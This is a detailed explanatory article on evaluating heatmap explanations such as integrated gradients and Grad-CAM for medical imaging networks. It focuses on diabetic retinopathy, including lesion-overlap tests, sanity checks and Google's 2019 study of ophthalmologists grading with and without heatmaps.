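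These maps came from an attention gate, a part of the network that learns during training how much weight to give each area of the image. Unlike integrated gradients, the method is therefore not post-hoc. The researchers computed SHAP attributions only for automatic tests, and the radiologists never rated them.

The gate works on a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 256 pixels of the input image. This grid causes some of the overly broad marking that annoyed the radiologists. Integrated gradients scores individual pixels, so it would avoid that problem, though it could still mark the wrong muscle.

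Some independent evidence supports the radiologists' low opinion of the maps. The researchers blurred each image in two orders, one starting with the most highlighted areas and the other with the least highlighted. If the maps marked what the network relied on, blurring the most highlighted areas first should have reduced its confidence much more. The average difference was 0.002, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. Either the maps marked areas that the network did not need, or the network found enough evidence elsewhere in the image.

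The distrust is harder to interpret. Poor maps are a reason to ignore the maps, but they don't show that the network's diagnoses are wrong. If the radiologists distrusted the network in practice, they might reject correct advice from a network that is usually right. But the 95% comes from tests on the researchers' own collection of 1,371 images, and the network could do worse at another hospital. The study did not compare the radiologists' diagnoses with and without the maps.

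### What a stated preference can show

People can reliably report whether they understand a heatmap and whether it arrives in time to be useful. Their complaints can also be specific enough to act on. For example, one of the seven radiologists noticed that the colour scale seemed out of line with the image. Doctors' willingness to use a heatmap matters too, because it won't improve their diagnoses if they refuse to look at it.

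Respondents are much less reliable on whether a heatmap improves their decisions. A technician who sees a red patch, agrees with the flag and repeats the exam doesn't find out whether the first recording was good enough. Confidence ratings, which Google also collected from its graders in the 2019 study, have the same weakness. Respondents may even like explanations they have misread. *Position* cites earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused.

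People can also prefer heatmaps that help them less. They tend to like a heatmap that marks what they expected to see. If the network makes the same mistake as the doctor, such a map will get a high rating and make the mistake harder to catch. An ugly, overly broad map could get a low rating and still draw a radiologist's attention to a muscle she had overlooked.

To measure the benefit, researchers have to compare decisions. When Lucic and colleagues published the interviews, they had designed a trial to do this in six clinics but had not yet run it. Technicians would work without the network, with its flags alone, or with flags and heatmaps, and each clinic would switch from one condition to another halfway through. The researchers would count how many of the repeated exams had needed repeating and how many of the bad exams the technicians had redone.

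## Tests of heatmaps against lesions marked by doctors

Researchers can test whether a heatmap marks the disease by having an ophthalmologist outline the lesions on a retinal photograph and then measuring how much of the heatmap falls inside the outlines. Several teams have done this for diabetic retinopathy, and others have run similar tests on X-rays.

### How medical imaging papers use integrated gradients

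Most medical researchers who use integrated gradients use it to illustrate a paper, in which they report a network's accuracy and print heatmaps of a few cases. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues, 2020) describes how teams in DR research apply one method to a handful of photographs and take the result as a sign that the network uses the right parts of the image. One of its examples is a team that used integrated gradients while validating a screening network in Africa.

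Studies in other specialties take a similar approach. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* prints integrated gradients maps of representative lung tissue samples beside maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. It presents the agreement between the two as evidence that the network focuses on the relevant structures. A few chosen samples can't show how often the maps highlight other areas. Singh and colleagues list further uses, including a study of breast scans that used integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to examine which features a network relied on to predict a tumour's oestrogen receptor status.

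In *DiaRet*, Patel, Lohakare and colleagues (2021) built a prototype browser application for grading poor-quality retinal photographs. They added blur, uneven light and artificial spots in various combinations to 516 good photographs, which gave them 4,128 training images. A doctor uploads a photograph and gets a grade, a probability for each of the five grades, and an integrated gradients overlay. The application then asks the doctor for the correct grade, which can go into a database for further training.

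The best network graded 66% of the photographs in one public collection correctly and 52.5% in another. Patel and colleagues did not compare the overlay with outlined lesions or try it with doctors. The overlay probably could not have marked the earliest disease, because they shrank the training photographs to 128 by 128 pixels. By Krause and colleagues' estimate, a microaneurysm would then fill less than a fifth of a pixel. The feedback feature could also return some of the network's mistakes to it as training labels, because the doctor gives a grade after seeing the network's grade and overlay.

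### How researchers score a map

A heatmap scores every pixel, but a doctor's outline only separates lesion from background. Researchers therefore usually pick a threshold and compare the pixels that score above it with the outline.

Suppose an ophthalmologist has outlined a 4-pixel haemorrhage in a 100-pixel photograph. Three of the 10 highest-scoring pixels lie inside the outline, including the highest of all. Two lie inside if the researcher keeps only the top 3.

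| Measure | Definition | Top 10 pixels kept | Top 3 pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the kept pixels that lie in the lesion | 3/10 = 0.30 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Recall | Share of the lesion that the kept pixels cover | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Intersection over union | Shared pixels divided by all pixels in either area | 3/11 = 0.27 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Dice | Twice the shared pixels divided by the sum of the two areas | 6/14 = 0.43 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
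| Any overlap | Whether at least one kept pixel lies in the lesion | Hit | Hit |
| Pointing game | Whether the single highest pixel lies in the lesion | Hit | Hit |

Both columns describe the same heatmap, so a score means little without the threshold.

An "any overlap" result also means little without a comparison with chance. Someone who marked 10 of the 100 pixels at random would touch the 4-pixel haemorrhage about 35% of the time. If the lesions covered 30 pixels, the random marks would touch a lesion about 98% of the time, so "any overlap" is a very easy test in an eye with widespread disease.

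Strict pixel measures can underrate a useful heatmap. A map that misses a one-pixel microaneurysm by one pixel scores zero, though a doctor who followed it would look in the right place. In the 2017 retinal example, only the rims of the lesions had positive attributions, so a researcher who kept only positive values would get low recall even though the map correctly located the lesions.

### Two comparisons of many methods on the same photographs

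Van Craenendonck and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with a coarse grid. They trained three networks to grade DR and applied ten heatmap methods to each, including integrated gradients. Their test images came from the Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD), a public collection that includes 81 photographs with the lesions outlined pixel by pixel.

The researchers laid a 10-by-10 grid over each photograph and ranked the cells by the amount of outlined lesion in them and, separately, by total heatmap score. They then measured what share of the 15 most diseased cells were also among the heatmap's top 15. Microaneurysms, the lesions that define mild disease, made up only 1% of the outlined pixels, so each of their pixels counted about 47 times as much as a haemorrhage pixel. Without this weighting, microaneurysms would hardly have affected the result.

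The 30 combinations of network and method scored between 0.21 and 0.51. Picking cells at random would give 0.15 on average, so the worst combinations were only a little better than chance. The best combination, Grad-CAM on the VGG16 network, found about half of the most diseased cells. In one photograph, its map gave no importance to a large bleed.

The comparison probably favours Grad-CAM, because Van Craenendonck and colleagues tried it on every layer of each network and kept the layer that matched the outlines best. They also tried 16 configurations of another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, but describe no such search for integrated gradients. The best method also depended on the lesion. Guided backpropagation on a different network did best for microaneurysms, with a score of 0.42. This fits the small size of these lesions, since Grad-CAM's map is too coarse to single them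 out.

In *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021) tested 14 heatmap methods on the same 81 photographs, using a pixel-level Dice measure. Their networks only had to separate healthy eyes from eyes with any DR. The team trained five copies of each network from different random starting points and averaged the five heatmaps.

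Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad matched the doctors' outlines significantly better than all the other methods, and integrated gradients came third. In a second test, on cross-sectional scans of eyes with macular degeneration, guided backpropagation again came first, but integrated gradients fell to twelfth of 14. Its rank on one kind of image therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank on another.

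These are best-case figures, because Ayhan and colleagues tried 20 display settings for each method and network and reported the one that agreed most with the doctors' outlines. A developer without outlined photographs could not choose a setting this way. For gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, they also ignored the sign of the scores, so the inside and the rim of a lesion both counted. Van Craenendonck and colleagues instead took the highest of the three colour scores at each pixel, so the two teams scored different maps even though they started from the same formula.

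The five copies of a network were about equally accurate but relied on different sets of lesions. In one photograph, two copies responded to haemorrhages, a microaneurysm and a cotton-wool spot. The other three did not respond to the cotton-wool spot, and one of them responded only to the microaneurysm in that area. All five correctly classified the eye as diseased. Low overlap with the doctors' outlines can therefore mean that a network needed only some of the lesions to reach the right answer.

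The outlines are also incomplete. In the same photograph, the networks picked out two haemorrhages that the doctors had not outlined, and a scoring program would count those pixels as errors. The IDRiD outlines omit beaded veins, abnormal small vessels and new vessels, although these signs define severe and proliferative disease.

Heatmaps from a newer type of network have not matched the doctors' outlines any better. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, adapted a large general-purpose image network to detect DR and tested Grad-CAM and a sharper variant, HiResCAM, on 49 IDRiD photographs. They did not test integrated gradients. Both methods had a mean Dice of about 0.13. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside an outlined lesion in 6 of the 49 photographs and HiResCAM's in 8, a difference that was not significant.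 These scores are much lower than the 0.51 on the 10-by-10 grid, partly because a map can highlight the right cell and still cover few lesion pixels.

### What the maps covered when the grade was wrong

Ayhan and colleagues scored heatmaps only for photographs that the network had classified correctly, as did Verma and colleagues, although doctors most need help with the photographs it misclassifies. Biswas and colleagues included both correctly and incorrectly classified photographs when they compared integrated gradients with Grad-CAM on a network that assigned all five grades.

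They first inspected the heatmaps of 103 IDRiD photographs by eye. The network graded about half of these photographs correctly. It misgraded all five eyes with mild retinopathy, although integrated gradients highlighted microaneurysms in three of them and Grad-CAM in four. It also misgraded 26 of the 32 eyes with moderate retinopathy, and integrated gradients highlighted microaneurysms in 25 of those 26. A heatmap that highlighted real lesions was therefore not evidence that the grade was correct.

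The same maps also marked a good deal of healthy retina. In the 26 misgraded moderate eyes, integrated gradients highlighted the optic disc 22 times and Grad-CAM highlighted it once. The disc is the pale area where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A black baseline's bias towards pale pixels may explain part of the difference.

The maps did show one fault that accuracy figures would not have shown. The network responded to spots that appeared in the same places in most of the photographs, probably because of dust or smudges on the camera lens. The integrated gradients maps showed this most clearly.

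Inspecting maps by eye takes too long for large collections, so Biswas and colleagues also automated the comparison. They kept the top 3% of pixels for integrated gradients and the top 10% for Grad-CAM, and counted a hit if any kept pixel fell inside a lesion. They first used lesion outlines drawn by other networks, but those networks often marked lesions in healthy eyes. They then repeated the test with doctors' outlines from the Retinal-Lesions collection. The table gives the integrated gradients results for 616 photographs from that collection, as shares of the photographs in each row.

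| Reference grade | Network's grade | Photographs | Map touched a microaneurysm | Map touched a retinal haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Correct | 238 | 93% | 90% |
| Moderate | Wrong | 177 | 74% | 56% |
| Severe | Correct | 74 | 93% | 99% |
| Severe | Wrong | 62 | 95% | 87% |
| Proliferative | Correct | 21 | 71% | 86% |
| Proliferative | Wrong | 44 | 82% | 93% |

In proliferative eyes, the maps touched both kinds of lesion more often when the grade was wrong. Severe eyes showed no consistent pattern. Only moderate eyes showed a clear gap in the expected direction, with the maps touching lesions more often when the grade was right. The percentages include photographs without the lesion in question, so this gap may exist because the misgraded moderate eyes had fewer lesions to touch.

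New vessels were more informative. The maps touched them in 14 of the 21 proliferative eyes that the network graded correctly and in 13 of the 44 that it graded incorrectly. A doctor would learn more from whether a map marks the sign that justifies the grade than from whether it marks any lesion.

The hit rates of integrated gradients are inflated because it marks many pixels and spreads them widely. The network used images of 672 by 672 pixels, so the top 3% is about 13,500 pixels. Scattered at random, that many pixels would touch a 100-pixel lesion about 95% of the time. The pixels marked by integrated gradients are not random, but they are spread far more widely than those marked by Grad-CAM, which form compact blobs. The higher hit rates of integrated gradients are therefore weak evidence that it finds lesions better than Grad-CAM.

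The original grades are also doubtful. Ophthalmologists who re-examined the Retinal-Lesions photographs gave a different grade in 640 of 1,593 cases. Biswas and colleagues used the original grades, so the network may have been right about some of the eyes in the "wrong" rows.

### Tests on X-rays

Radiologists have outlined abnormalities on large collections of chest X-rays, so heatmaps can be tested against these outlines too. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods, including integrated gradients, on two public radiology datasets, one of them for pneumothorax (air around the lung). They concluded that heatmaps need more scrutiny before anyone relies on them in medical imaging. To show where an abnormality is, they recommend a network trained to detect or outline it.

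Their advice applies to retinal screening too. A network trained on outlined lesions learns to find them, and a researcher can measure directly how many it misses. A heatmap of a grading network shows lesions only to the extent that the network used them. Outlining lesions takes more work than grading, however, because it requires many judgements per photograph instead of one.

A separate benchmark compared seven methods, again including integrated gradients, with radiologists' markings on the same chest X-rays. According to the summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma, Grad-CAM located the abnormalities best, but all seven methods differed from the human benchmark.

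The glaucoma study suggests that the network matters as much as the method. Most of its maps for glaucoma eyes in the researchers' own photographs highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, where doctors also look. The network was less accurate on photographs from other sources, and its maps no longer agreed with medical criteria, even where the loss of accuracy was slight. A hospital therefore can't assume that maps which looked sensible in a published paper will look sensible for photographs from its own cameras.

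### Agreement with doctors and faithfulness to the network

All these scores measure whether a map agrees with doctors. They don't measure faithfulness, which is whether the map marks what the network used. If a network relied only on dust on the lens, a faithful map would mark only the dust and score zero against the doctors' outlines. A map can also agree with doctors without explaining a network's grade, since a simple filter for small, high-contrast spots would mark many haemorrhages and hard exudates without any grading network.

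One way to test faithfulness is to damage the image, as the researchers did with the muscle scans. Ayhan and colleagues divided each photograph into 64 patches and replaced them with random noise, four at a time, starting with the patches with the highest heatmap scores. The network's confidence in disease fell faster than when they replaced patches in random order. They also ran the test with the doctors' outlines instead of a heatmap, to see whether the network depended on the areas doctors considered diseased.

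A photograph full of noisy squares is unlike anything the network was trained on, so the network's confidence might fall because of the noise itself. To avoid this problem, Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from the images and trained a new network on what was left. If the pixels mattered, the new network should be much less accurate. According to Van Craenendonck and colleagues, most methods did no better in this test than choosing pixels at random.

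Van Craenendonck and colleagues see this as contradicting their finding that the methods beat chance, but both results can be true. Hooker and colleagues used everyday photographs, where an object usually fills many pixels and a new network can learn from whatever remains. They also measured how much information the pixels carry for a newly trained network, which is not quite the same as what the original network used.

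Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. The randomised network can no longer classify anything, so a map that explains the trained network ought to change. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when they randomised the upper layers.

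Guided backpropagation is also the method that agreed best with the doctors in Ayhan and colleagues' tests. The two findings are compatible if the method mostly reproduces edges and fine detail from the photograph. Retinal lesions are small and stand out from their surroundings, so its heatmaps would cover many of them whatever the network had learned. Doctors would probably like these heatmaps, but would learn little from them about why the network chose its grade.

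Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients maps still looked much like the input image after they had randomised the network. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, replied that this happened because the analysis ignored the sign of the scores and included pixels that match the baseline. Those pixels score zero in any network, so they make maps from different networks look alike. In a retinal photograph, the black border around the eye would have this effect. Once Sundararajan and Taly corrected for both problems, the scores from the trained and randomised networks were uncorrelated.

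Their reply is a better defense of the scores than of the overlay a doctor sees. Many overlays show only the magnitude of each score, so two sets of scores can look similar on the screen even if they are uncorrelated once the signs are included.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to testing a heatmap method by comparing its maps from a trained and a random network. If one object dominates a picture, both maps may mark it even when the method responds to the network's weights, so the result depends on which pictures the researchers chose. This matters for retinal photographs, where a few dark or yellow spots stand out against a fairly even background.

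*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied four criteria to networks that read X-rays of the arm and shoulder: whether a map locates the abnormality, whether it changes when the weights are randomised, whether retraining the same network gives a similar map, and whether a different network does. No method met all four. Integrated gradients passed the randomisation test but did not locate abnormalities well enough to meet the first criterion, which is the opposite of how guided backpropagation can fail.

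The randomisation test is also easy to pass, because it replaces the whole network with noise. Smaller changes may be harder to see. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so slightly that experts had trouble picking out the altered ones. In a commercial prototype, these alterations could lower the network's performance, measured as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, by 8.6% while its heatmaps stayed the same. A radiologist could not have detected this drop from the heatmaps.

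## The 2019 experiment in which ophthalmologists graded with and without heatmaps

A heatmap can highlight the right lesions without helping a doctor grade the eye. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues at Google measured whether heatmaps improved the grades of ten ophthalmologists. Seeing the network's grades helped the doctors find more referable disease. In most cases, adding the heatmap helped no more than showing the network's grades alone, and it led the doctors to report disease in some healthy eyes.

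### Readers, photographs and conditions

The ten doctors graded 1,796 photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes on the five-level scale. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was a retina fellow who had recently finished training. The photographs came from EyePACS, a company that arranges remote reading of retinal images. About 70% showed no DR, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019), which interviewed Ehsan Rahimy, a retina surgeon on the research team.

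Google used the network that Krause and colleagues trained for their study of grader variability. Sayres and Krause (2018) report in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, a post on Google's research blog, that the network's agreement with the specialists' consensus had a kappa of 0.84. Individual ophthalmologists scored 0.80 to 0.84 and individual retina specialists 0.82 to 0.91, so the doctors were getting advice from a grader about as good as they were.

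In the grades-only condition, the doctors saw the photograph with a histogram of the network's confidence in each grade. In the third condition, they also saw a heatmap that marked in green the areas that drove the prediction.

The histogram gives a doctor more than a single answer. If the bar for "none" is the longest but the bar for "moderate" is also long, the doctor knows that the network found some evidence of disease. Singh and colleagues note that readers could also switch the assistance on and off.

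*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an abstract on Google's research site, describes an earlier version of the experiment with nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. Each doctor read every photograph once, in one of the three conditions. An even split would give each doctor about 600 photographs per condition, and each photograph three readings per condition. The two cases in Google's blog post fit this split, with three doctors in each condition. The final version had ten doctors, who can't be divided evenly among three conditions, so its plan must have been slightly different.

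No doctor saw a photograph twice, so none could remember an earlier answer. But the unassisted and assisted grades of each photograph came from different doctors. The comparison is fair only if good and weak doctors, and easy and hard photographs, are spread evenly across the conditions.

Sayres and colleagues scored the grades against a reference standard that retina specialists had settled by discussion. They measured sensitivity and specificity at several levels of severity, the share of photographs given exactly the right grade, and a version of kappa that penalises an error by the square of its size. The penalty is 1 for calling a healthy eye mild and 4 for calling it moderate. They also recorded how confident the doctors felt, on a five-point scale, and how long they took.

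### Sensitivity and specificity for referable disease

The table gives the average results for moderate-or-worse DR, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Unassisted | Grades only | Grades plus heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) |
| Specificity | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

The histogram raised sensitivity by 8.1 points, and adding the heatmap raised it by another 1.2 points. The interval for grades plus heatmap contains the whole interval for grades only, so these figures aren't good evidence that the heatmap helped doctors catch referable disease. They don't rule out a small benefit either. The same doctors worked in all three conditions, and a comparison within each doctor could detect a difference that these intervals don't show.

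The interval is 14 points wide for unassisted grading and 5 points wide for grades only, most likely because the doctors differed a lot when they worked alone and less once they all saw the same advice. With the heatmap, the interval widened to about 8 points, perhaps because some doctors used the marks better than others.

Sayres and colleagues write that sensitivity rose "without a corresponding drop in specificity". That is fair for the grades-only condition, where specificity fell by half a point. With the heatmap, it fell by 1.1 points from the unassisted level, and the intervals for those two conditions barely overlap. This drop is still much smaller than the gain in sensitivity, but a screening programme sees many more healthy people than diseased ones, so even a small drop can affect a lot of patients.

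### What this would mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose doctors screen 1,000 people using one photograph per person, and 200 of those people have moderate-or-worse DR. If the doctors perform like the average reader in the experiment, the results look like this.

| | Unassisted | Grades only | Grades plus heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, of 200 | 41 | 25 | 23 |
| False referrals, of 800 | 27 | 31 | 36 |
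| All referrals | 186 | 206 | 213 |

Showing the grades prevents about 16 missed cases and adds 4 false referrals. Almost any screening programme would accept that trade, because a missed patient can lose sight and a false referral uses up an appointment. Adding the heatmap prevents about 2 more missed cases and adds 5 more false referrals. Someone who thinks a missed case is more than twice as bad as a false referral could still accept that, but the further reduction in missed cases may not be real. The confidence intervals are 15 to 30 missed cases with the heatmap and 20 to 30 with grades only.

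With heatmaps, doctors caught slightly more disease and referred slightly more healthy people. This could be because they became more willing to report disease, without getting better at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones.

When disease is rarer, the heatmap adds more false referrals for each missed case it prevents. In Krause and colleagues' data, about 12% of the photographs showed moderate-or-worse diabetic retinopathy. If 100 of 1,000 patients had it, the heatmap would prevent about one missed case and add about five false referrals.

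In practice, patients usually have both eyes photographed, and a positive grade in either leads to referral. If errors in the two eyes were independent, false referrals would rise to about 54, 61 and 70. The errors probably aren't independent, since the same camera and the same doctor produce both grades, so the true figures would lie between the single-eye figures and these.

### Accuracy on diseased and healthy eyes

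Sayres and colleagues also compared the accuracy of doctors' exact grades on the five-level scale. Doctors were more accurate with the model's grades alone than without help (P < 0.001). With both grades and a heatmap, they were more accurate on eyes with diabetic retinopathy (P < 0.001) but less accurate on eyes without it (P = 0.006). A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference.

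Sayres and colleagues don't say in their abstract what they compared the heatmap readings with. The sentence before the heatmap result is about assisted and unassisted grading, so readers would naturally assume that the same comparison continues. Singh and colleagues seem to have read it that way, since they report that accuracy on healthy eyes fell when doctors used the assistance.

The paper's discussion suggests that the comparison was with grades only. *Explainability*, a web essay about what to show a model's users, quotes two passages from it. In one, Sayres and colleagues say the heatmaps caused the loss by leading doctors to overcall healthy eyes, mostly as mild DR. In the other, they report that accuracy with heatmaps rose during the experiment until it matched accuracy with grades only.

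The essay also reports that the heatmaps had no effect on eyes with DR, although the abstract gives an improvement with P < 0.001. Both can be true if the improvement was over unassisted doctors and the heatmaps added no benefit beyond the grades alone. The two P values would then refer to different comparisons, which is odd because they appear in the same sentence. The loss on healthy eyes is still more likely to be relative to grades only, but this isn't settled.

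The result is more serious if doctors graded healthy eyes less accurately with the heatmap than with no help, because a clinic would then have to weigh that harm against the benefits of the grades and heatmap together. If they were less accurate only in comparison with seeing the grades alone, the clinic could avoid the harm by showing the histogram without the heatmap.

Grading an eye without DR as mild is a full error on exact grades but carries the smallest possible penalty on the weighted kappa. It doesn't count as an error in specificity for moderate-or-worse DR, because mild disease falls below the referral line, so the 1,000-patient table leaves out most of the overcalling. In Singapore, this mistake wouldn't change the patient's next appointment, but her doctor might tell her that diabetes has begun to damage her eyes.

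### The earlier version with nine readers

Taly and colleagues report how often the doctors chose exactly the right grade for an eye with disease, figures that are missing from the later abstract. The network alone graded 57.5% of these eyes correctly.

| | Exact grade correct, eyes with disease |
|---|---|
| Doctors unassisted | 47.5 ± 5.6% |
| Doctors with grades only | 56.9 ± 5.5% |
| Doctors with grades plus heatmap | 61.5 ± 5.5% |

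The heatmap looks more useful here than it did for referral decisions. It added 4.6 points, about half of what the grades added, and with it the doctors scored higher than the network. Taly and colleagues don't define the margins after the ± signs, but each is larger than the heatmap's gain.

Even if the heatmap produced this gain on diseased eyes, it could have made little difference to overall accuracy. About 30% of the photographs showed disease, so a gain of 4.6 points on those adds about 1.4 points to accuracy on the whole set. A loss of two points on the other 70% would cancel it.

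Taly and colleagues did conclude that for most cases grades plus heatmap was only as effective as grades alone, and the final paper repeats this. They also name three situations in which the heatmap did help:

- The eye had some DR and the network was uncertain about the grade. The histogram is then fairly flat and offers little guidance, so it makes sense that a doctor would gain from knowing where to look.
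- The photograph was of low quality.
- The eye had proliferative disease with signs that doctors often miss, such as the scars that laser treatment leaves on the retina. These scars are evidence of earlier proliferative disease, even when no new vessels are visible.

This is the best evidence from the project for showing heatmaps selectively, but it is weak. Taly and colleagues give no figures for any of the three situations. Eyes with proliferative disease are uncommon in a screening sample, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will by chance find some where the heatmap seems to help. Sayres and colleagues don't mention these cases in the abstract of the final paper.

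### General ophthalmologists and retina specialists

Rahimy told Ophthalmology Times that the benefit depended on the reader's training. General ophthalmologists were less accurate than the network when working alone and matched it with either kind of assistance. Retina specialists matched the network when working alone and exceeded it with assistance.

The general ophthalmologists' result is compatible with copying the network, because a doctor who always chose the longest bar would score exactly as well as the network did. The specialists scored higher than the network, so they must have used some judgment of their own. They could probably tell when a shorter bar was the right one.

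In one of Google's published cases, the reference panel had graded the eye as moderate. Two of three unassisted doctors saw no disease, and the tallest bar in the network's histogram was also for "none", with a shorter bar for "moderate". All three doctors who saw the histogram chose moderate. Sayres and Krause suggest that the shorter bar made them examine the photograph more carefully.

The two versions of the study differ on who surpassed the network. Taly and colleagues name retina fellows and trainees, but Sayres and colleagues name retina specialists. Only the group's label may have changed, since a fellow is a specialist in training. Adding a reader and changing the analysis may also have moved the result from one group to another, which can easily happen when a comparison rests on four or five people.

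### Confidence, reading time and practice

Doctors reported more confidence with the model's grades than without them, and still more with the heatmap. But the heatmaps improved accuracy little on most eyes and led to mistakes on healthy ones. Neither abstract reports confidence separately for correct and incorrect grades, so the doctors may also have become more confident in their mistakes.

The assistance also slowed the readers down. Nale (2018) reported in *Deep learning methods extend physician expertise* that Sayres, at a conference in April 2018, put the extra time in the nine-reader version at 10 to 30 seconds per photograph. He considered this reasonable because it led to better decisions. For 1,000 photographs, that adds 3 to 8 hours of an ophthalmologist's work, or roughly 10 to 30 minutes for each of the 16 or so extra cases found in the example above.

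Reading time rose with each level of assistance, whether or not the eye had DR. The doctors didn't know beforehand that anyone was timing them. They got faster in all three conditions as the experiment went on, most of all with grades plus heatmap.

Accuracy with the heatmap improved over the same period. Sayres and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors learned to use the heatmaps, but the doctors could also have learned to ignore them. Doctors who stopped studying the green marks would read faster, stop overcalling healthy eyes, and end up about as accurate as doctors who saw only the histogram, and all of these changes occurred. If the doctors had learned to get something extra from the heatmaps, their accuracy should have ended above the grades-only level. According to the passages from the discussion that *Explainability* quotes, it had only caught up.

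### Why heatmaps might lower accuracy on healthy eyes

Sayres and colleagues expected the loss. They argue that integrated gradients mainly shows evidence for a positive prediction, such as lesions in an eye with DR, and isn't useful for a negative one. This makes sense, because a healthy eye has no lesions, so there is no particular location for a heatmap to mark.

If the software explains the network's score for "none" (a healthy eye), it still marks in green the areas that raised that score, perhaps a vessel or the edge of the optic disc. A doctor who has just seen green marks on haemorrhages in other photographs could easily take these for suspected lesions. For this reason, Sundararajan, Xu, Taly, Sayres and colleagues at Google advise developers in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (2019) to print the name of the predicted class and its score beside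 the heatmap.

If the software explains a disease score instead, the brightness scale can be misleading. The simplest display gives the highest attribution in each picture full brightness and scales the others to match. For example, a diseased eye might have a disease score of 0.93 and a strongest pixel that contributes 0.006, while a healthy eye has a score of 0.03 and a strongest pixel that contributes 0.0002. The two pixels would appear equally bright, although the second contributes one-thirtieth as much. A doctor looking at the healthy eye would see a vivid mark at a pixel that barely affected the score.

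Researchers studying how to display heatmaps also tested a clipped version, which shows every pixel above the 95th percentile at full brightness. If the percentile comes from each picture's own scores, about one pixel in 20 will be at full brightness in every eye, healthy or not, or about 30,000 pixels in a 779-by-779 photograph. Using the same scale for all patients would fix this by leaving a healthy eye's map nearly blank, but it would also make weak evidence in a diseased eye harder to see.

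Clipping is used because the simplest display hides too much of the attribution. In a photograph of a fireboat, roughly the only visible pixels were the 500 strongest, which held just 7.7% of the total attribution. Showing 80% of it would take about 150,000 of a million pixels. For one eye with severe DR, the simple display left out many of the microaneurysms and haemorrhages that the clipped version showed.

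Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists which display better supported their grading, with two of the five judging each photograph. On 87 photographs, they preferred the simple display to the clipped one by about two to one, mostly because the clipped version highlighted irrelevant features. On 51 photographs, they preferred outlines around the important areas to the clipped version by a similar margin. Outlines were also the default in Google's cloud service. When the doctors rejected the outlines, it was usually because an outline had missed something important. The researchers did not measure whether any display made the grades more accurate, but the results show that the same attributions can lead a doctor to different mistakes, depending on how the developer draws them.

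The network can also be at fault. One clipped map marked the notch, a feature at the edge of some retinal photographs that has nothing to do with disease. The researchers suspected that certain makes of camera had been used for more of the diseased eyes in the training data, and that the network had therefore learned to treat the notch as a sign of DR. On a healthy eye, such a mark could seem to justify a false grade.

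These explanations predict different errors. Misleading brightness or an unlabelled class would harm readings of healthy eyes that the network had graded correctly. A network that relied on notches or dust would do most harm where its grade was wrong. Sayres and colleagues don't separate the two groups in their abstract, but the difference affects the remedy. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a hospital in Navarre that hides the heatmap whenever the network finds no disease. This would protect only the healthy eyes that the network had graded correctly.

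The five-level scale makes these mistakes easy, because a single microaneurysm, which can look like dust, separates "none" from "mild". A green mark near a dark dot can easily persuade a doctor to change the grade. Spending longer on a healthy photograph also gives the doctor more chances to find a suspicious dot, marked or not.

Some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct. Graders often miss microaneurysms, as Krause and colleagues found, so the heatmap could have highlighted real ones that the reference panel had overlooked. This probably explains only a few cases, since the panel's discussions would have caught many of the missed lesions. It also doesn't explain why the overcalling faded, because doctors who were finding real lesions would have had no reason to stop reporting them.

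The fading fits best with the explanation that doctors at first took the marks on healthy eyes as warnings and then learned otherwise. If so, a short explanation at the start might have prevented much of the harm. In a 2025 reader study from Tübingen, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, the researchers did tell their readers that some marked regions might be healthy.

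### How Google and others presented the results

Sayres and Krause announced the paper on Google's blog on 13 December 2018, the day it was due to appear online. They wrote that showing explanations to ophthalmologists could increase the accuracy and confidence of their grading. They reported a significant increase in accuracy when ophthalmologists were assisted by predicted scores together with heatmaps.

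A reader of the post would probably conclude that the heatmaps contributed to this increase. The post leaves out the paper's finding that grades plus heatmap was mostly only as effective as grades alone, and the loss on healthy eyes. Both of its worked cases compare unassisted doctors with doctors who saw only grades, so neither shows a heatmap changing a doctor's mind. One is the moderate eye described above, and the other is a proliferative eye that two of three unassisted doctors missed and all three doctors with the network's predictions caught.

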